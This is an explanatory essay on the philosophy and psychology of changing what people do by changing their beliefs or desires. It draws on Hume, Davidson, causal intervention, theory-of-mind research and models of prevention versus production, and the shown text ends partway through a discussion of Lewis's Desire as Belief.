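# Changing What People Do by Changing Their Beliefs or Desires

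## Beliefs, desires and the idea of intervening on another mind

People ordinarily explain what someone does by what that person wants and believes. Anne walks to the post office because she wants to send a parcel and believes the office is open. If she had nothing to send, or thought the office had closed for the day, she would stay at home. Wu, Schulz and Saxe (2024) use this example in *How to Change a Mind* to show that anyone who wants to change what Anne does can try to change what she believes, what she wants, or both. A friend could change her belief by telling her that the office is closed, or remove her desire to go by posting the parcel for her.

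Theory of mind is the everyday ability to understand people's actions in terms of mental states such as beliefs and desires. In the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Henry Wellman also calls it common-sense belief-desire psychology. His example is seeing a woman search her purse and thinking that she wants something, perhaps her phone, and believes it is in there. Interest in the subject grew after 1978, when David Premack and Guy Woodruff published an article asking whether the chimpanzee has a theory of mind, and developmental psychologists took up the same question about children. The ability is called a "theory" because nobody can see a belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* sets out the view that people infer mental states as the hidden causes of behaviour, much as scientists infer causes they cannot observe. Some philosophers agree that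 people have this ability but reject that account of how it works.

A belief is what a person takes to be true. The beliefs that matter most here are about whether an action will get a result, such as whether walking to the post office will get a parcel mailed. A desire is what a person wants, and its strength matters only relative to the person's other desires. Anne may want to send her parcel but want even more to stay out of the rain. The persuader is the person or system trying to change an action, even by means other than words, and the target is the one whose action the persuader is trying to change.

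### How a belief and a desire cause an action

The Scottish philosopher David Hume argued in *Of the influencing motives of the will* that people learn what causes what by reasoning, but that reasoning alone doesn't move them to act, since nobody cares how a cause and effect are connected if they are indifferent to both. The prospect of pleasure or pain motivates them, and reasoning only directs that motivation. Anne could know the opening hours and never leave her chair. Hume also noticed that changing a belief can change a desire. Someone may long for a fruit because they think it is delicious, and stop wanting it once another person shows them they are mistaken. Philosophers now call the claim that belief alone cannot motivate action "Humean", although Sandis, in *Hume and the Debate on 'Motivating Reasons'*, argues that Hume's own position does not fit the terms of the modern debate.

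Saying that a belief and a desire cause an action goes further than saying that they make sense of it. *Reasons, actions, and the will* recounts that many philosophers in the middle of the twentieth century were convinced that a person's reasons could not cause anything. The American philosopher Donald Davidson did most to change their minds, with his 1963 paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", which opens the collection *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001).

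Davidson holds that whenever someone acts for a reason, they have a "pro attitude" towards actions of a certain kind and believe that their action is of that kind. He calls this pair the primary reason for the action and claims that it causes the action. The term "pro attitude" is broader than "desire" in ordinary speech. It covers urges, moral principles, social conventions and passing whims, and the agent need not think the action worthwhile. In Davidson's example, a man might have a yen all his life to drink a can of paint without ever believing it worth doing. "Desire" has the same broad meaning here, so someone who visits an aunt purely out of duty counts as wanting to visit her.

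Davidson argues that a belief and a desire together cause an action when a person acts because of them. Suppose a man wants to lose weight, believes that exercise would help, and exercises. He may still be exercising for some other reason, perhaps to keep a friend company. His wish to lose weight would justify the exercise either way, so justification cannot distinguish acting on that wish from merely having it. Davidson's answer is that when the man acts on the wish, the wish and the belief cause him to exercise. Davidson more or less concedes that this argument rests on the lack of a rival explanation, so a good rival would weaken it. The distinction matters to a persuader because telling the man that exercise does nothing for his weight will stop him only if weight was the reason he acted on.

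Davidson's opponents objected that causes come with laws, whereas no law connects wanting something with doing it. Davidson agrees that generalizations about reasons will never yield reliable predictions, because people weigh many reasons against one another. But he replies that a person who watches a rock break a window knows what broke it, even without being able to predict which blows will break which windows. Still, knowing why Anne is going to the post office is not enough to know what she would do if that reason disappeared, since another may take its place.

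The belief–desire model also doesn't cover everything people do. Peter Carruthers argues in a 2025 book, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that it deals badly with habits, fast skilled performances and many emotional reactions. A driver who turns towards the old office on the first morning of a new job is acting from habit and doesn't believe that work is in that direction. Trying to correct the driver's beliefs would therefore address the wrong cause.

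### Observing a cause and setting it

Two things can go together without one causing the other, and intervening on one of them can show whether it does. Low air pressure, for example, both lowers the reading on a barometer and brings storms, so a low reading is a good reason to expect a storm. But pushing the needle down by hand gives no reason to expect one, because the weather does not depend on the needle.

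An intervention sets a cause to a new value from outside. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes it with a "do" operator, which keeps it apart from observation:

P(storm | reading = low) > P(storm)

P(storm | do(reading = low)) = P(storm)

The first line gives the probability of a storm for someone who observes a low reading, the second for someone who sets it. Setting the reading stops air pressure from determining it and leaves every other causal connection in place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* surveys theories of causation based on this idea. Very roughly, they hold that one thing causes another if changing the first in the right way would change the second.

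An intervention has to be made in the right way to show that one thing causes another. An experimenter who checks the air pressure before deciding where to set a barometer's needle will still find that low readings coincide with storms. A doctor who gives patients a useless drug may see them recover because taking a drug has a placebo effect. In both cases, the outcome follows the intervention even though the needle and the drug do nothing to cause it. A surgical intervention avoids both problems because it changes a single cause and affects the outcome only through that cause. A fat-handed intervention changes several causes at once. Remarks can easily be fat-handed, because a listener who learns that the post office is closed may also wonder why the speaker was so keen to mention it.

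### Prediction and planning

People use theory of mind to predict what others will do, and also to plan how to change what others think and do. Planning means simulating the consequences of possible actions and choosing the one with the best expected result. Most research since Premack and Woodruff has treated theory of mind as a means of prediction. *Planning with Theory of Mind* (Ho, Saxe and Cushman, 2022) compares this to supposing that a theory of cooking is mainly good for guessing what will come out of the kitchen, and argues that it misses much of the point of theory of mind.

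Their running example is Harold, who usually buys his lunch from a Lebanese food truck. This morning Harold saw the truck in the north lot. It has since moved to the south lot, but he doesn't know that. His friend Grace might want to predict where he will go at lunchtime, or to get him to the truck.

Grace could make the prediction using only what Ho and colleagues call a predictive model, a record of which events tend to accompany or follow which. She may have noticed, from watching Harold on many other days, that when he wants Lebanese food he goes to the last place he saw the truck. Even if she doesn't know why he does this, she can then predict that he will walk north.

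People can also influence each other through habit. If Harold smiles whenever Grace uses a certain turn of phrase, and she enjoys his smile, she may come to use the phrase more often around him. Computer scientists call this model-free reinforcement learning. Grace has learned that using the phrase is rewarding, but she has learned nothing about what goes on in Harold's mind. Her habit can influence him reliably without giving her any way to predict what he will do.

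A causal model can be used for both prediction and intervention. In Grace's model, seeing the truck in the north lot makes Harold believe it is there, and this belief combines with his desire for Lebanese food to produce a plan to go north. Grace can run the model forwards to predict his walk, or start with the walk she wants him to take and look for a change in belief or desire that would cause it.

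Suppose Harold uses the south door of the building only when the truck is in the south lot. His using that door is then an excellent sign that he is heading for the south lot, but Grace can't get him there by making him use it. If she urges him to leave by the south door, he will do so, then turn around and walk north, because he still believes the truck is there. Like the barometer needle, his use of the door is correlated with the outcome but doesn't cause it. Grace does better to tell him to look out of the south window, because seeing the truck changes the belief his plan is based on.

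A poor predictor can also make a good intervention. Ho and colleagues imagine that Grace wants to get Harold to the truck without letting their officemate Luke know where it is. She announces that there are free t-shirts in the south lot. Both men form the same belief, but only Harold wants a t-shirt, so only he goes. Someone looking only at records of past lunchtimes would not have thought of using t-shirts to lead anyone to Lebanese food. Grace thinks of this by combining a belief she can create with a desire she knows Harold has.

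Ho and colleagues use invented cases to argue about what planning requires. They do not claim that people plan all the time, and they think it plausible that habit lies behind a large proportion of the things people do to influence each other. If Grace had to direct Harold to the truck every day, she would soon stop working out how to do it each time. Planning takes more effort, including a search through countless things one could say or do, but it is worthwhile when the goal is new or circumstances have changed. Since habit can also succeed, changing somebody's behaviour is weak evidence of a causal model. Ho and colleagues list among their open questions how to tell a planned intervention from a habitual one.

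### What the false-belief task can show

The same difficulty affects the best-known test of theory of mind. In a typical false-belief task, a child sees Jill put a toy in a drawer and leave. While she is away, someone moves the toy to a cupboard, and the experimenter asks the child where Jill will look for it when she comes back. Younger children say the cupboard, where the toy is. According to Wu and colleagues, children across cultures begin to give the right answer, the drawer, between the ages of four and five.

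Psychologists have usually taken the right answer to mean that the child understands that Jill acts on what she thinks, even when she is wrong. But Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* that a child could also answer correctly by using the rule that people look for things where they last saw them. This rule mentions no beliefs, and is the same sort of regularity that let Grace predict Harold's walk. This does not prove that children rely on such a rule, but the task cannot distinguish those who do from those who understand that Jill's beliefs cause her actions.

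Moore and colleagues distinguish associative theory of mind, which maps cues to behaviour, from causal theory of mind, which treats mental states as the causes of behaviour. Planning theory of mind is their term for using the causal kind in an interaction to choose how to change another mind. They also observe that the child in a false-belief task only watches Jill and never has to intervene. One way to tell whether someone is using a rule or a causal model is to test them in a situation where they have not learned a rule. Grace may know from experience how Harold reacts to an empty north lot, but she is unlikely to know from experience how he would react to finding a gorilla or his grandmother there. Another way is to ask for an intervention, which Wu and colleagues call the litmus test of a causal understanding. They use the belief–desire model to predict that such a test will show it can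 take less to keep Anne from the post office than to send her there.

### Routes to changing an action

Some ways of changing what a person does require much more knowledge of that person's mind than others. To change Harold's action by changing the relevant belief, Grace might email him about the truck or show him a picture of it. She needs to know what he believes now and that he wants Lebanese food, because if he does not want it, the news will not change what he does.

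Another way to change what someone does is to change what they want, or how much they want it. Grace could feed Harold pizza until he is full, or tell him that the truck had been poisoned. Ho and colleagues count the second as a change of desire, even though it works by giving him a new belief, as the correction about Hume's fruit does. To change the right desire, Grace has to know which one lies behind Harold's action. In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle adds emotion to belief and desire as another "lever" for controlling people. But Davidson's scheme already accounts for many emotions through desire. For example, claustrophobia can explain why a man leaves a cocktail party, since people want to get away from what they fear.

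A plain request looks simpler. In Enoch's *Giving Practical Reasons* (2011), someone who has written a mediocre draft asks a person with no particular interest in the topic to read it, which gives that person a reason to do so. Enoch thinks the request does more than point out a reason that already existed. Weltman disagrees in *What Makes Requests Normative?*, arguing that requests don't create reasons and give them only by revealing information relevant to what to do. If Weltman is right, a request is a modest case of changing what someone does by changing their beliefs. Anne learns that a friend would like her to go to the post office, and she goes because she already wants to oblige. On either view, the friend needs only a very simple model of Anne, in which she will understand the request and is generally willing to help.

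New incentives change the consequences of an action without changing the target's tastes. For example, Grace could pay Harold to go to the south lot. Jotwell explains that, in Enoch's terms, such a change triggers a reason the person already had. A higher price can deter a buyer who was already unwilling to spend the rent money. The persuader needs to know roughly what the target values, but it is often enough to assume that the target, like almost anyone, wants money and wants to avoid pain. The target also has to know about the incentive, since a fine can't deter people who haven't heard of it, so this method also works through a belief.

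Physical force is the only means that doesn't require a model of the target's mind. Kiener's *Coercion* defines coercion as the use of force or threats to control a person's actions, but the two work differently. A threat adds a bad consequence to an option, and it works only if Anne believes the threat and cares about the consequence. A locked front door keeps her from the post office whatever she believes or wants. Force is much less useful for making her act. Two strong men could carry Anne to the post office, but on Davidson's account she would not be doing anything for a reason, and her parcel would still be at home.

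## Why preventing an action can take less than producing one

A light goes out if someone turns off the switch, cuts the power or unscrews the bulb. It comes back on only when the switch is on, the circuit is live and a working bulb is in place. Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, use this example to explain how something can be a cause without being enough by itself. People think of the switch as the cause because it is usually the last thing to change. Rothman and Greenland call a minimal set of conditions that inevitably produces an effect a sufficient cause, and each condition in the set a component cause.

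If Anne goes to the post office only when she believes it is open and wants to send something, a friend can keep her at home by changing either the belief or the desire. If she thinks the office is closed and doesn't want to send anything, the friend has to change both to get her there. Wu and colleagues predict this asymmetry from the belief–desire model.

The asymmetry is a matter of logic. As Suzuki (2025) points out in *Unraveling Causality*, when a mechanism requires several conditions, removing any one of them stops it by definition, so no experiment could show otherwise. Experiments can, however, test whether actions depend on a belief and a desire in this way, or whether people think they do.

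Preventing an action can also take less knowledge than producing one. Rothman and Greenland observe that people can prevent some cases of a disease without identifying every component cause. Similarly, a friend who tells Anne that the post office is closed doesn't need to know whether she was going there to send a parcel or to buy stamps. To get her to go, the friend would have to find out which belief or desire she lacks.

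### Four starting points

Let B stand for Anne's belief that the post office is open, D for her desire to send a parcel, and A for her going. The strict rule is

A = B AND D

from which it follows that

NOT A = (NOT B) OR (NOT D).

Preventing the action can take fewer changes because Anne goes only if she has both the belief and the desire, so removing either one keeps her at home. The table below applies this rule to each combination of belief and desire, and gives the fewest changes that would make her go or keep her at home.

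| Believes the office is open | Wants to send a parcel | Goes | Changes to make her go | Changes to keep her at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 0 | 1 |
| Yes | No | No | 1 | 0 |
| No | Yes | No | 1 | 0 |
| No | No | No | 2 | 0 |

If Anne is about to go, one change will stop her. If she lacks both the belief and the desire, it takes two changes to make her go. But if she has a parcel ready and only thinks the office is closed, telling her that it is open is enough. So preventing an action takes fewer changes than producing it only when the person lacks both the belief and the desire.

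Much everyday persuasion addresses people who already have either the belief or the desire needed to act. A post office that advertises new Saturday hours relies on some of the people who see the notice already wanting to send a parcel.

Suppose that of 100 people who stay at home, 20 lack only the belief that the office is open, 50 lack only the desire to send something, and 30 lack both. Convincing all of them that the office is open would get 20 to go, and giving all of them something to send would get 50 to go. Doing both would get all 100 to go, 30 more than the two efforts would get in total if made separately. If 100 people were already on their way, convincing them all that the office is closed would stop everyone, and so would removing their desire to send anything.

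Which of the required factors people lack also affects which one looks like the cause. Rothman and Greenland describe yellow shanks, a trait that appears only in certain strains of fowl and only when they eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains sees the trait in only one and considers it genetic. Another farmer, who keeps only the susceptible strain and feeds some birds yellow corn and others white, attributes the trait to diet. Similarly, in the week before Christmas, when nearly everyone has something to post, knowing the opening hours will seem to decide who goes to the post office. In a village where everybody knows the hours, having a parcel will seem to decide it. The trip requires both belief and desire in either place, so neither observation shows that one matters more than the other.

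Producing an action may be no more work than preventing one when a single remark can change both belief and desire. Wu and colleagues point out that most of the ordinary ways people influence one another affect both. For example, someone who hears that there is an ice cream truck at the park learns where to get ice cream and probably starts wanting some.

The strict rule also assumes that having both the belief and the desire is enough for a person to act. *Intention beyond desire* (2023) attributes this assumption to classical theory and considers intention as another factor when desires conflict. If Anne also has to form an intention before she acts, the table grows to eight rows, and she still goes in only one of them. Making her go could then take three changes, while keeping her at home would still take one. Each added requirement widens this gap for someone who starts out meeting none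 of them.

No short list of conditions is literally sufficient for an action, either. Woodward, in *Reflections on Some Strategies for Causal Inference in Psychiatry*, observes that almost nothing people call a cause is always followed by its effect. Anne could believe the office is open and want to send her parcel, but slip on the stairs before she gets there. The rule is about what she does in ordinary circumstances, with her health, the stairs and much else taken for granted.

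Even when removing either the belief or the desire would be enough to prevent an action, a persuader may want to remove both in case one returns. If Anne stays at home only because she thinks the post office is closed, she may go once a neighbour who has just walked past it tells her it is open. If her friend has also posted the parcel, she has no reason to go even if she learns that the office is open.

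### When belief and desire come in degrees

People are often unsure whether an action will work, and they want some things more than others. The philosopher J. L. Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, treats all-or-nothing causes as a limiting case of causes that vary in magnitude, and the strict rule has a graded version too. Let p be the target's believed chance of success, v the strength of the target's desire for the result, and c the cost of acting, measured on the same scale as v. The target acts when

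p × v > c.

Because the rule multiplies belief by desire, neither can produce an action if the other is zero. Adding them instead would have the odd consequence that someone who was certain the post office was closed would still walk there if they wanted to send a parcel badly enough.

These numbers are made up to show how the rule works. Suppose the trip costs Anne 4, and she starts with p = 0.2 and v = 2.

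| | p | v | p × v | Goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.2 | 2 | 0.4 | No |
| Stronger belief only | 0.9 | 2 | 1.8 | No |
| Stronger desire only | 0.2 | 10 | 2 | No |
| Both stronger | 0.9 | 10 | 9 | Yes |

So far, the result is the same as under the strict rule, since Anne goes only after both changes. The result for prevention is also the same. If she starts with p = 0.9 and v = 10, she will stop going if p falls below 0.4, because 0.4 × 10 = 4. She will also stop if v falls below about 4.4, because 4 ÷ 0.9 is about 4.4.

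But the graded rule allows exceptions that the strict rule does not. With p still at 0.2, a desire above 20 is enough, because 0.2 × 20 = 4. If the parcel contains her brother's passport and he flies on Friday, Anne may well walk to a post office she thinks is probably closed. A strong belief cannot make up for a weak desire in the same way, because a probability cannot be higher than 1. With v = 2, p × v is only 2 even if she is certain that the post office is open, so she stays at home.

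Prevention can fail if the change is too small. A remark that lowers Anne's confidence from 0.9 to 0.5 leaves p × v at 5, so she still goes. A persuader who changes only her belief has to remove more than half of her confidence to stop her, which may be hard if she passed the office this morning. Although one change can be enough to prevent an action, two smaller ones might be easier to make. If p falls to 0.6 and v to 6, the product is 3.6 and Anne stays at home, though neither change alone would have stopped her.

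The persuader could also change the cost. If a new counter opened next door and reduced the cost to 0.3, Anne would go even with p = 0.2 and v = 2. If heavy rain raised the cost above 9, she would stay at home even with p = 0.9 and v = 10. An invitation to lunch could have the same effect, if the cost includes what she gives up by going.

Under the graded rule, a change in belief also has more effect on someone with a stronger desire. Raising p from 0.2 to 0.9 adds 1.4 to the product when v is 2, but 7 when v is 10. Likewise, raising v from 2 to 10 adds 1.6 when p is 0.2, but 7.2 when p is 0.9.

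Rothman and Greenland show the same pattern in disease, using hypothetical rates of head and neck cancer. The rates per 100,000 person-years are 1 case among people who neither smoke nor drink, 3 among those who only drink, 4 among those who only smoke and 12 among those who do both. Smoking adds 3 cases among people who don't drink and 9 among people who do. Among people who do both, 75% of cases are attributable to smoking and 67% to drinking. These percentages add up to more than 100 because some cases require both causes and count towards each. For the same reason, it makes little sense to ask what share of Anne's trip is due to her belief and what share to her desire.

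The same message can therefore have very different effects even when it is equally convincing. Suppose that 1,000 people wrongly think the post office is closed on Saturdays, and a notice corrects them all. The notice brings in 50 people if 50 of them have a parcel to send, but 400 if 400 do, as might happen in December.

Whether people combine belief and desire by multiplying them is an empirical question. The nearest evidence comes from expectancy-value theory, in which expectancy is how well people expect to do at something and value is how much they enjoy it or care about it. *Who Took the "×" out of Expectancy-Value Theory?* reports that the product of the two was once central to the theory but had disappeared from published research more than 25 years before the study. It used data on 398,750 15-year-olds in 57 countries, taking students' confidence in their ability at science as expectancy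 and their enjoyment of science as value. Each was associated with greater engagement, and they interacted positively, meaning that confidence was more strongly associated with engagement among students who enjoyed science more.

This supports the graded rule only weakly. Nobody changed the students' confidence or enjoyment, so the results cannot show what changing them would do. Enjoying science is also different from wanting the result of a particular action. A positive interaction shows only that confidence and enjoyment are each more strongly associated with engagement when the other is high. The strict rule is the stronger claim that people do not act at all without both. Trautwein, Marsh and colleagues, in *Probing for the multiplicative term in modern expectancy-value theory*, report that educational psychologists now usually treat expectancy and value as adding to each other, and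 that the product of the two typically plays no major role in their models.

### Attempts that may fail

Attempts to change a belief or a desire often fail. Suppose each attempt has a 0.6 chance of success, independent of the others. If Anne starts with neither the belief nor the desire, both attempts must succeed to produce the action, and the chance of that is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. If she starts with both, removing either one prevents the action. The chance of preventing it is 0.6 with a single attempt, and 1 − (0.4 × 0.4) = 0.84 with one attempt on her belief and another on her desire.

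Extra attempts do not easily make up the difference. Someone who makes two attempts to create the belief and two to create the desire has a 0.84 chance of creating each, and so about a 0.71 chance of making Anne go. These four attempts are less likely to succeed than two attempts at prevention.

Trying to change both can therefore be sensible even for prevention. The second attempt raises the chance of success from 0.6 to 0.84, which is worthwhile if it takes little effort and is unlikely to backfire. Wu and colleagues make this point about their own experiments, in which adults often chose to change both the belief and the desire even when the goal was to stop an action. This choice doesn't show that they thought both changes were necessary, since they may just have wanted to make success more likely. A persuader who can see whether the first attempt worked will need the second only 40%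 of the time.

These chances are correct only if the attempts are independent, and in practice they may not be. If Anne trusts her friend, she may believe what the friend says about the opening hours and also accept the offer to post her parcel. If she doesn't, both attempts are likely to fail. If the attempts always succeed or fail together, the chance of success is 0.6 for both producing and preventing the action, and the asymmetry disappears.

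Between these extremes, the chance that both attempts succeed and the chance that at least one does always add up to 1.2, the sum of their separate chances. So anything that makes the attempts more likely to succeed or fail together helps someone who wants to produce an action exactly as much as it hurts someone who wants to prevent one. Anne would be more likely to stay at home if a different person told her the news about the opening hours, as long as she found that person equally believable.

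### When an action has several reasons

Anne has only one reason to go to the post office, but people often have several reasons for what they do. The man in Davidson's argument wants to lose weight, but he may be exercising to keep a friend company. Suppose he also exercises to sleep better, and any one of these three reasons would be enough to get him to the gym. He would then still go if someone persuaded him that exercise does nothing for his weight.

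To keep him at home, a persuader has to defeat all three of his reasons for going to the gym. If one attempt at each has a 0.6 chance of success, the chance of defeating them all is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 0.22. Another man has none of these reasons, but needs only one to go. If each attempt to give him a reason has a 0.6 chance of success, the chance that three attempts will get him to the gym is 1 − (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4), or about 0.94. In this case, preventing the action is harder than producing it.

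Mackie's analysis of causes explains how both results are possible. His main example is a house fire that experts trace to a short circuit. The short circuit wasn't necessary for a fire, because an overturned oil stove could also have started one. It wasn't sufficient either, because the fire also needed inflammable material nearby and no sprinkler in the right place. But it was an indispensable part of a set of conditions that were together sufficient. Mackie calls such a cause an INUS condition, meaning an insufficient but necessary part of a set of conditions that is itself unnecessary but sufficient for the result.

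If each letter stands for a condition, a result that can come about in three ways has the form

ABC or DEF or GHI.

The result occurs if any one of the sets is complete. A persuader can produce it by completing whichever set has the least missing, but to prevent it must remove at least one condition from every complete set. If there is only one set, the formula reduces to ABC and works like the light switch. Prevention gets easier as the sets get longer, and harder as more of them are complete.

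The chances of 0.22 and 0.94 rest on the assumption that one successful attempt can create or destroy a reason. But a reason consists of a belief and a desire, and giving someone a new reason may mean creating both. The next table, also only an illustration, is based on one attempt on every belief and one on every desire, again with a 0.6 chance of success each. The target starts with none of the beliefs and desires in the column for producing the action, and with all of them in the column for preventing it.

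| Number of separate reasons | Chance of producing the action | Chance of preventing the action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.74 | 0.59 |

On these assumptions, preventing the action is still easier than producing it when there are two reasons, because each reason is easier to destroy than to create. When there are three reasons, preventing the action becomes harder than producing it.

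Extra reasons also make it harder to find out why someone acts. Mackie discusses a case in which lightning strikes a barn full of straw just as a tramp throws a burning cigarette butt into it. Removing only the lightning or only the cigarette would not have saved the barn, and Mackie thinks most people would hesitate to call either one the cause of the fire. According to *Notes on Chapter 1 of Mackie's The Cement of the Universe*, Mackie proposed in a later book that a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened in the circumstances, but immediately admitted that cases like this are a problem for the proposal.

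A persuader who tests whether a reason matters by removing it will run into the same problem. The man may keep going to the gym after giving up hope of losing weight, even if that hope was one of his reasons, because he still wants to see his friend and sleep well. Woodward describes this as one cause masking the difference that another makes. Removing the masking cause can reveal that difference. If the friend moved away and the man began to sleep well without exercise, his beliefs about his weight might then affect whether he goes.

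Gatto and Campbell (2010), in *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective*, warn epidemiologists about the same mistake. They call sufficient causes redundant when a person has acquired all the components of more than one, and so would have become ill even without one of them. They distinguish the people in whom an exposure caused disease from the smaller group who would have stayed healthy throughout the study without it. Likewise, counting how many people quit the gym after changing their minds about exercise and weight would miss those who had been going for their weight but had another sufficient reason to continue.

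A reason can also be held in reserve, having no influence until another reason disappears. In an example Mackie discusses, Smith and Jones commit a crime, but if they hadn't, the head of their criminal organisation would have sent other members to do it. Similarly, a man who loses interest in his weight might only then notice how much he enjoys the company at the gym. A persuader who had earlier counted his reasons for going would have missed this one.

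Prevention becomes much easier still if the reasons have something in common. Mackie imagines a cricket team whose wicket-keeper, the player who stands behind the batsman to stop the ball, is also a good batsman. He is injured during the match and cannot bat, and his substitute drops a vital catch. Either the loss of his batting or the dropped catch would have been enough to lose the match, and the injury led to both. Similarly, all the man's reasons for going to the gym depend on his belief that it is open. Convincing him that it is closed would keep him at home without changing his views about weight, sleep or friendship. If this has a 0.6 chance of success, it is nearly three times as likely to work as trying to defeat the three reasons separately.

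Gatto and Campbell show that shared components also make redundancy more common. In one of their examples, everybody has the exposure under study, and 40% of people have each of the other components. If two sufficient causes have no component in common, 6.4% of people will have both complete. If they share a component, 16% will, because there are fewer separate conditions to meet. People whose reasons share a belief should therefore be more likely to have several sufficient reasons at once, although a persuader would then need to change only that belief.

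The shared component can also be a desire. Suppose the man wants only to live longer, and thinks that exercise will help by strengthening his heart, reducing his weight and improving his sleep. If he stopped caring about living longer, he would have no reason left to go. If he learned only that exercise did nothing for his weight, he would still have reason to go for the sake of his heart and his sleep.

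## Philosophical arguments: can a belief or a desire be changed by itself?

The claim that a persuader can keep Anne from the post office by changing either her beliefs or her desires assumes that the persuader can change one without the other. Some philosophers think that wanting something is believing that it is good, so changing Anne's desires would require changing her beliefs. Others doubt that a remark can ever change just one thing in a person's mind. Another objection is that persuading people means giving them reasons they can assess, rather than working on their minds from outside.

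### What argument can do to a desire

Hume thought that argument can change a desire only by changing a belief that the desire rests on. He says that a "passion", his word for both desires and emotions, can be unreasonable in two ways. It may rest on a false belief that something exists, as when someone fears a burglar who isn't there. Or a person acting on it may choose means that won't achieve what they want. Even in these cases the mistake is, strictly speaking, in the judgment, and the passion yields without resistance once the person sees the mistake. If no judgment is mistaken, argument has nothing to correct, so people who knowingly prefer a lesser good to a greater one are not going against reason as Hume understands it.

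People want many things as a means to something else. Hume calls the willing of a means "secondary", because it lasts only as long as the person thinks the means will work. Suppose Anne wants to go to the post office to send her brother his passport, and wants him to have it because she loves him. A friend can end her desire to go by telling her that the office is closed, or her desire to send the passport by telling her that her brother has cancelled his trip. No similar news would stop her caring about her brother. Hume counts benevolence, resentment, the love of life and kindness to children among the desires that people have by nature.

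Arguing someone out of wanting a means to an end is therefore a way of changing a belief. The rule that Anne goes to the post office only if she has both the belief and the desire avoids this overlap, because the desire in the rule is to send the parcel. She can still want that after learning that the office is closed. If the desire in the rule were to go to the post office, that news would remove both the belief and the desire.

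What a person wants for its own sake can also depend on a belief. Hume observes that an injured person may want to see the culprit punished without expecting to gain by it. Telling this person that revenge brings no benefit will probably have no effect, but proof that someone else did it may end the resentment.

Hume also argues that reason alone can no more prevent an action than produce one, because only a contrary impulse can resist a passion, and anything able to supply such an impulse could also have produced an action unaided. But a new belief can keep Anne at home without resisting her wish to send her parcel. If she learns that the post office is closed, she sees that walking there won't fulfil the wish. A warning that the road is icy works differently, since the trip would still get the parcel sent. It stops Anne only if she wants to avoid a fall more than she wants to send the parcel.

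Hume thinks that people mistake calm desires for reason because calm desires produce so little feeling. On his account, a smoker who quits after reading about lung disease does so because the reading engaged their love of life, even if they seem to have reasoned their way out of wanting to smoke. They may still want cigarettes, but want to live more. Hume's position is hard to test because whenever an argument seems to give someone an entirely new desire, a follower of Hume can answer that it drew on a calm one they already had.

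### Changing a desire without argument

Desires often change without anyone giving a reason. Hume, in *Of liberty and necessity*, counts desire among the passions that arise immediately from pleasure or pain, so experience can directly change what people want. In the simplest case, satiation, Grace fills Harold with pizza so that he won't want Lebanese food, and she doesn't have to convince him of anything.

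Harold's hunger would go away even if he had no idea what he had eaten. Posting Anne's parcel for her looks similar, but it ends her desire to send it only once she believes that it has gone. If her friend posts it secretly, she will still want to send it and may spend the morning looking for it.

Repetition and reward can also change what people want. *The Theory Crisis in Psychology* (Eronen and Bringmann, 2021) lists the mere-exposure effect, people's tendency to prefer familiar things to unfamiliar ones, among psychology's robust findings. It also mentions reinforcement, a concept psychologists apply to things as different as constantly checking a phone and giving children candy for behaving well.

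Reward may work by teaching a belief, however. In classical conditioning, an animal learns that one event predicts another, as when a bell comes before food. In instrumental conditioning, it learns that something it does brings a result, as when a rat gets food by pressing a lever. Woodward, in *Interventionist Theories of Causation in Psychological Perspective*, reports that how fast rats press depends on the difference the lever makes:

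ΔP = P(food | press) − P(food | no press).

As pressing a lever makes less difference to whether food arrives (as ΔP approaches zero), rats tend to press less, even if they still get food. People's judgments of how strongly an action causes a result follow much the same pattern. A child who tidies a bedroom for candy may likewise have learned that tidying gets candy, without coming to like tidying any more than before. The parents could test this by stopping the candy. If the child keeps tidying long after noticing that the candy has stopped, that is some evidence of a new desire, although a habit would look the same.

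Vivid experiences are harder to classify as changing a belief or a desire. Hume notes that fear and aversion become intense when harm is immediate, and *A Treatise of Human Nature* has separate sections on how custom, imagination and distance affect the passions. A driver may know for years that a road is dangerous but slow down only after skidding on it. The skid may have made the driver care more about a risk they had already estimated correctly, or it may have raised their estimate.

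These methods can change desires that no argument would change, which supports the idea that desires offer a separate route to changing what people do. But only satiation is a clear case of changing a desire without changing the relevant beliefs.

### If wanting something means believing it good

Some philosophers disagree with Hume and hold that a person who believes something would be good must also want it. If they are right, argument could change any desire, including the desire for something for its own sake. In 1988 the American philosopher David Lewis stated this view precisely, under the name "Desire as Belief", in order to refute it.

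Even if Lewis's opponents are right, preventing an action can still require fewer changes than producing one. Anne would go to the post office only if she believed both that the trip would get her parcel sent and that sending it would be good. If she lacked both beliefs, a persuader would have to instill both to get her to go, but if she held both, losing either would keep her at home. The persuader's choice of methods would change, however, because evidence and argument would then be the way to change what she wants as well as what she expects.

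Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, set out Lewis's version, in which a rational person wants something exactly as much as they believe it to be good:

V(A) = C(A is good).

Here V(A) is how much the person wants A to be true, on a scale from 0 to 1, and C is how confident they are. Lewis's simplest argument against this equation needs one more assumption, Invariance, which is that finding out that A is true doesn't change how much a person values it. Together they imply

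C(A is good | A) = C(A is good).

In other words, learning that A is true must never affect how confident the person is that A is good. Lewis shows that a rational person cannot meet this requirement while learning from evidence in the standard way, by ruling out the possibilities it excludes and scaling up the probabilities of the rest in proportion.

Suppose Anne doesn't know whether the post office will stay open late on Friday, or whether it would be good if it did. She thinks the four combinations of answers are equally likely.

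| | Will open late | Won't open late |
|---|---|---|
| Late opening would be good | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Late opening would not be good | 0.25 | 0.25 |

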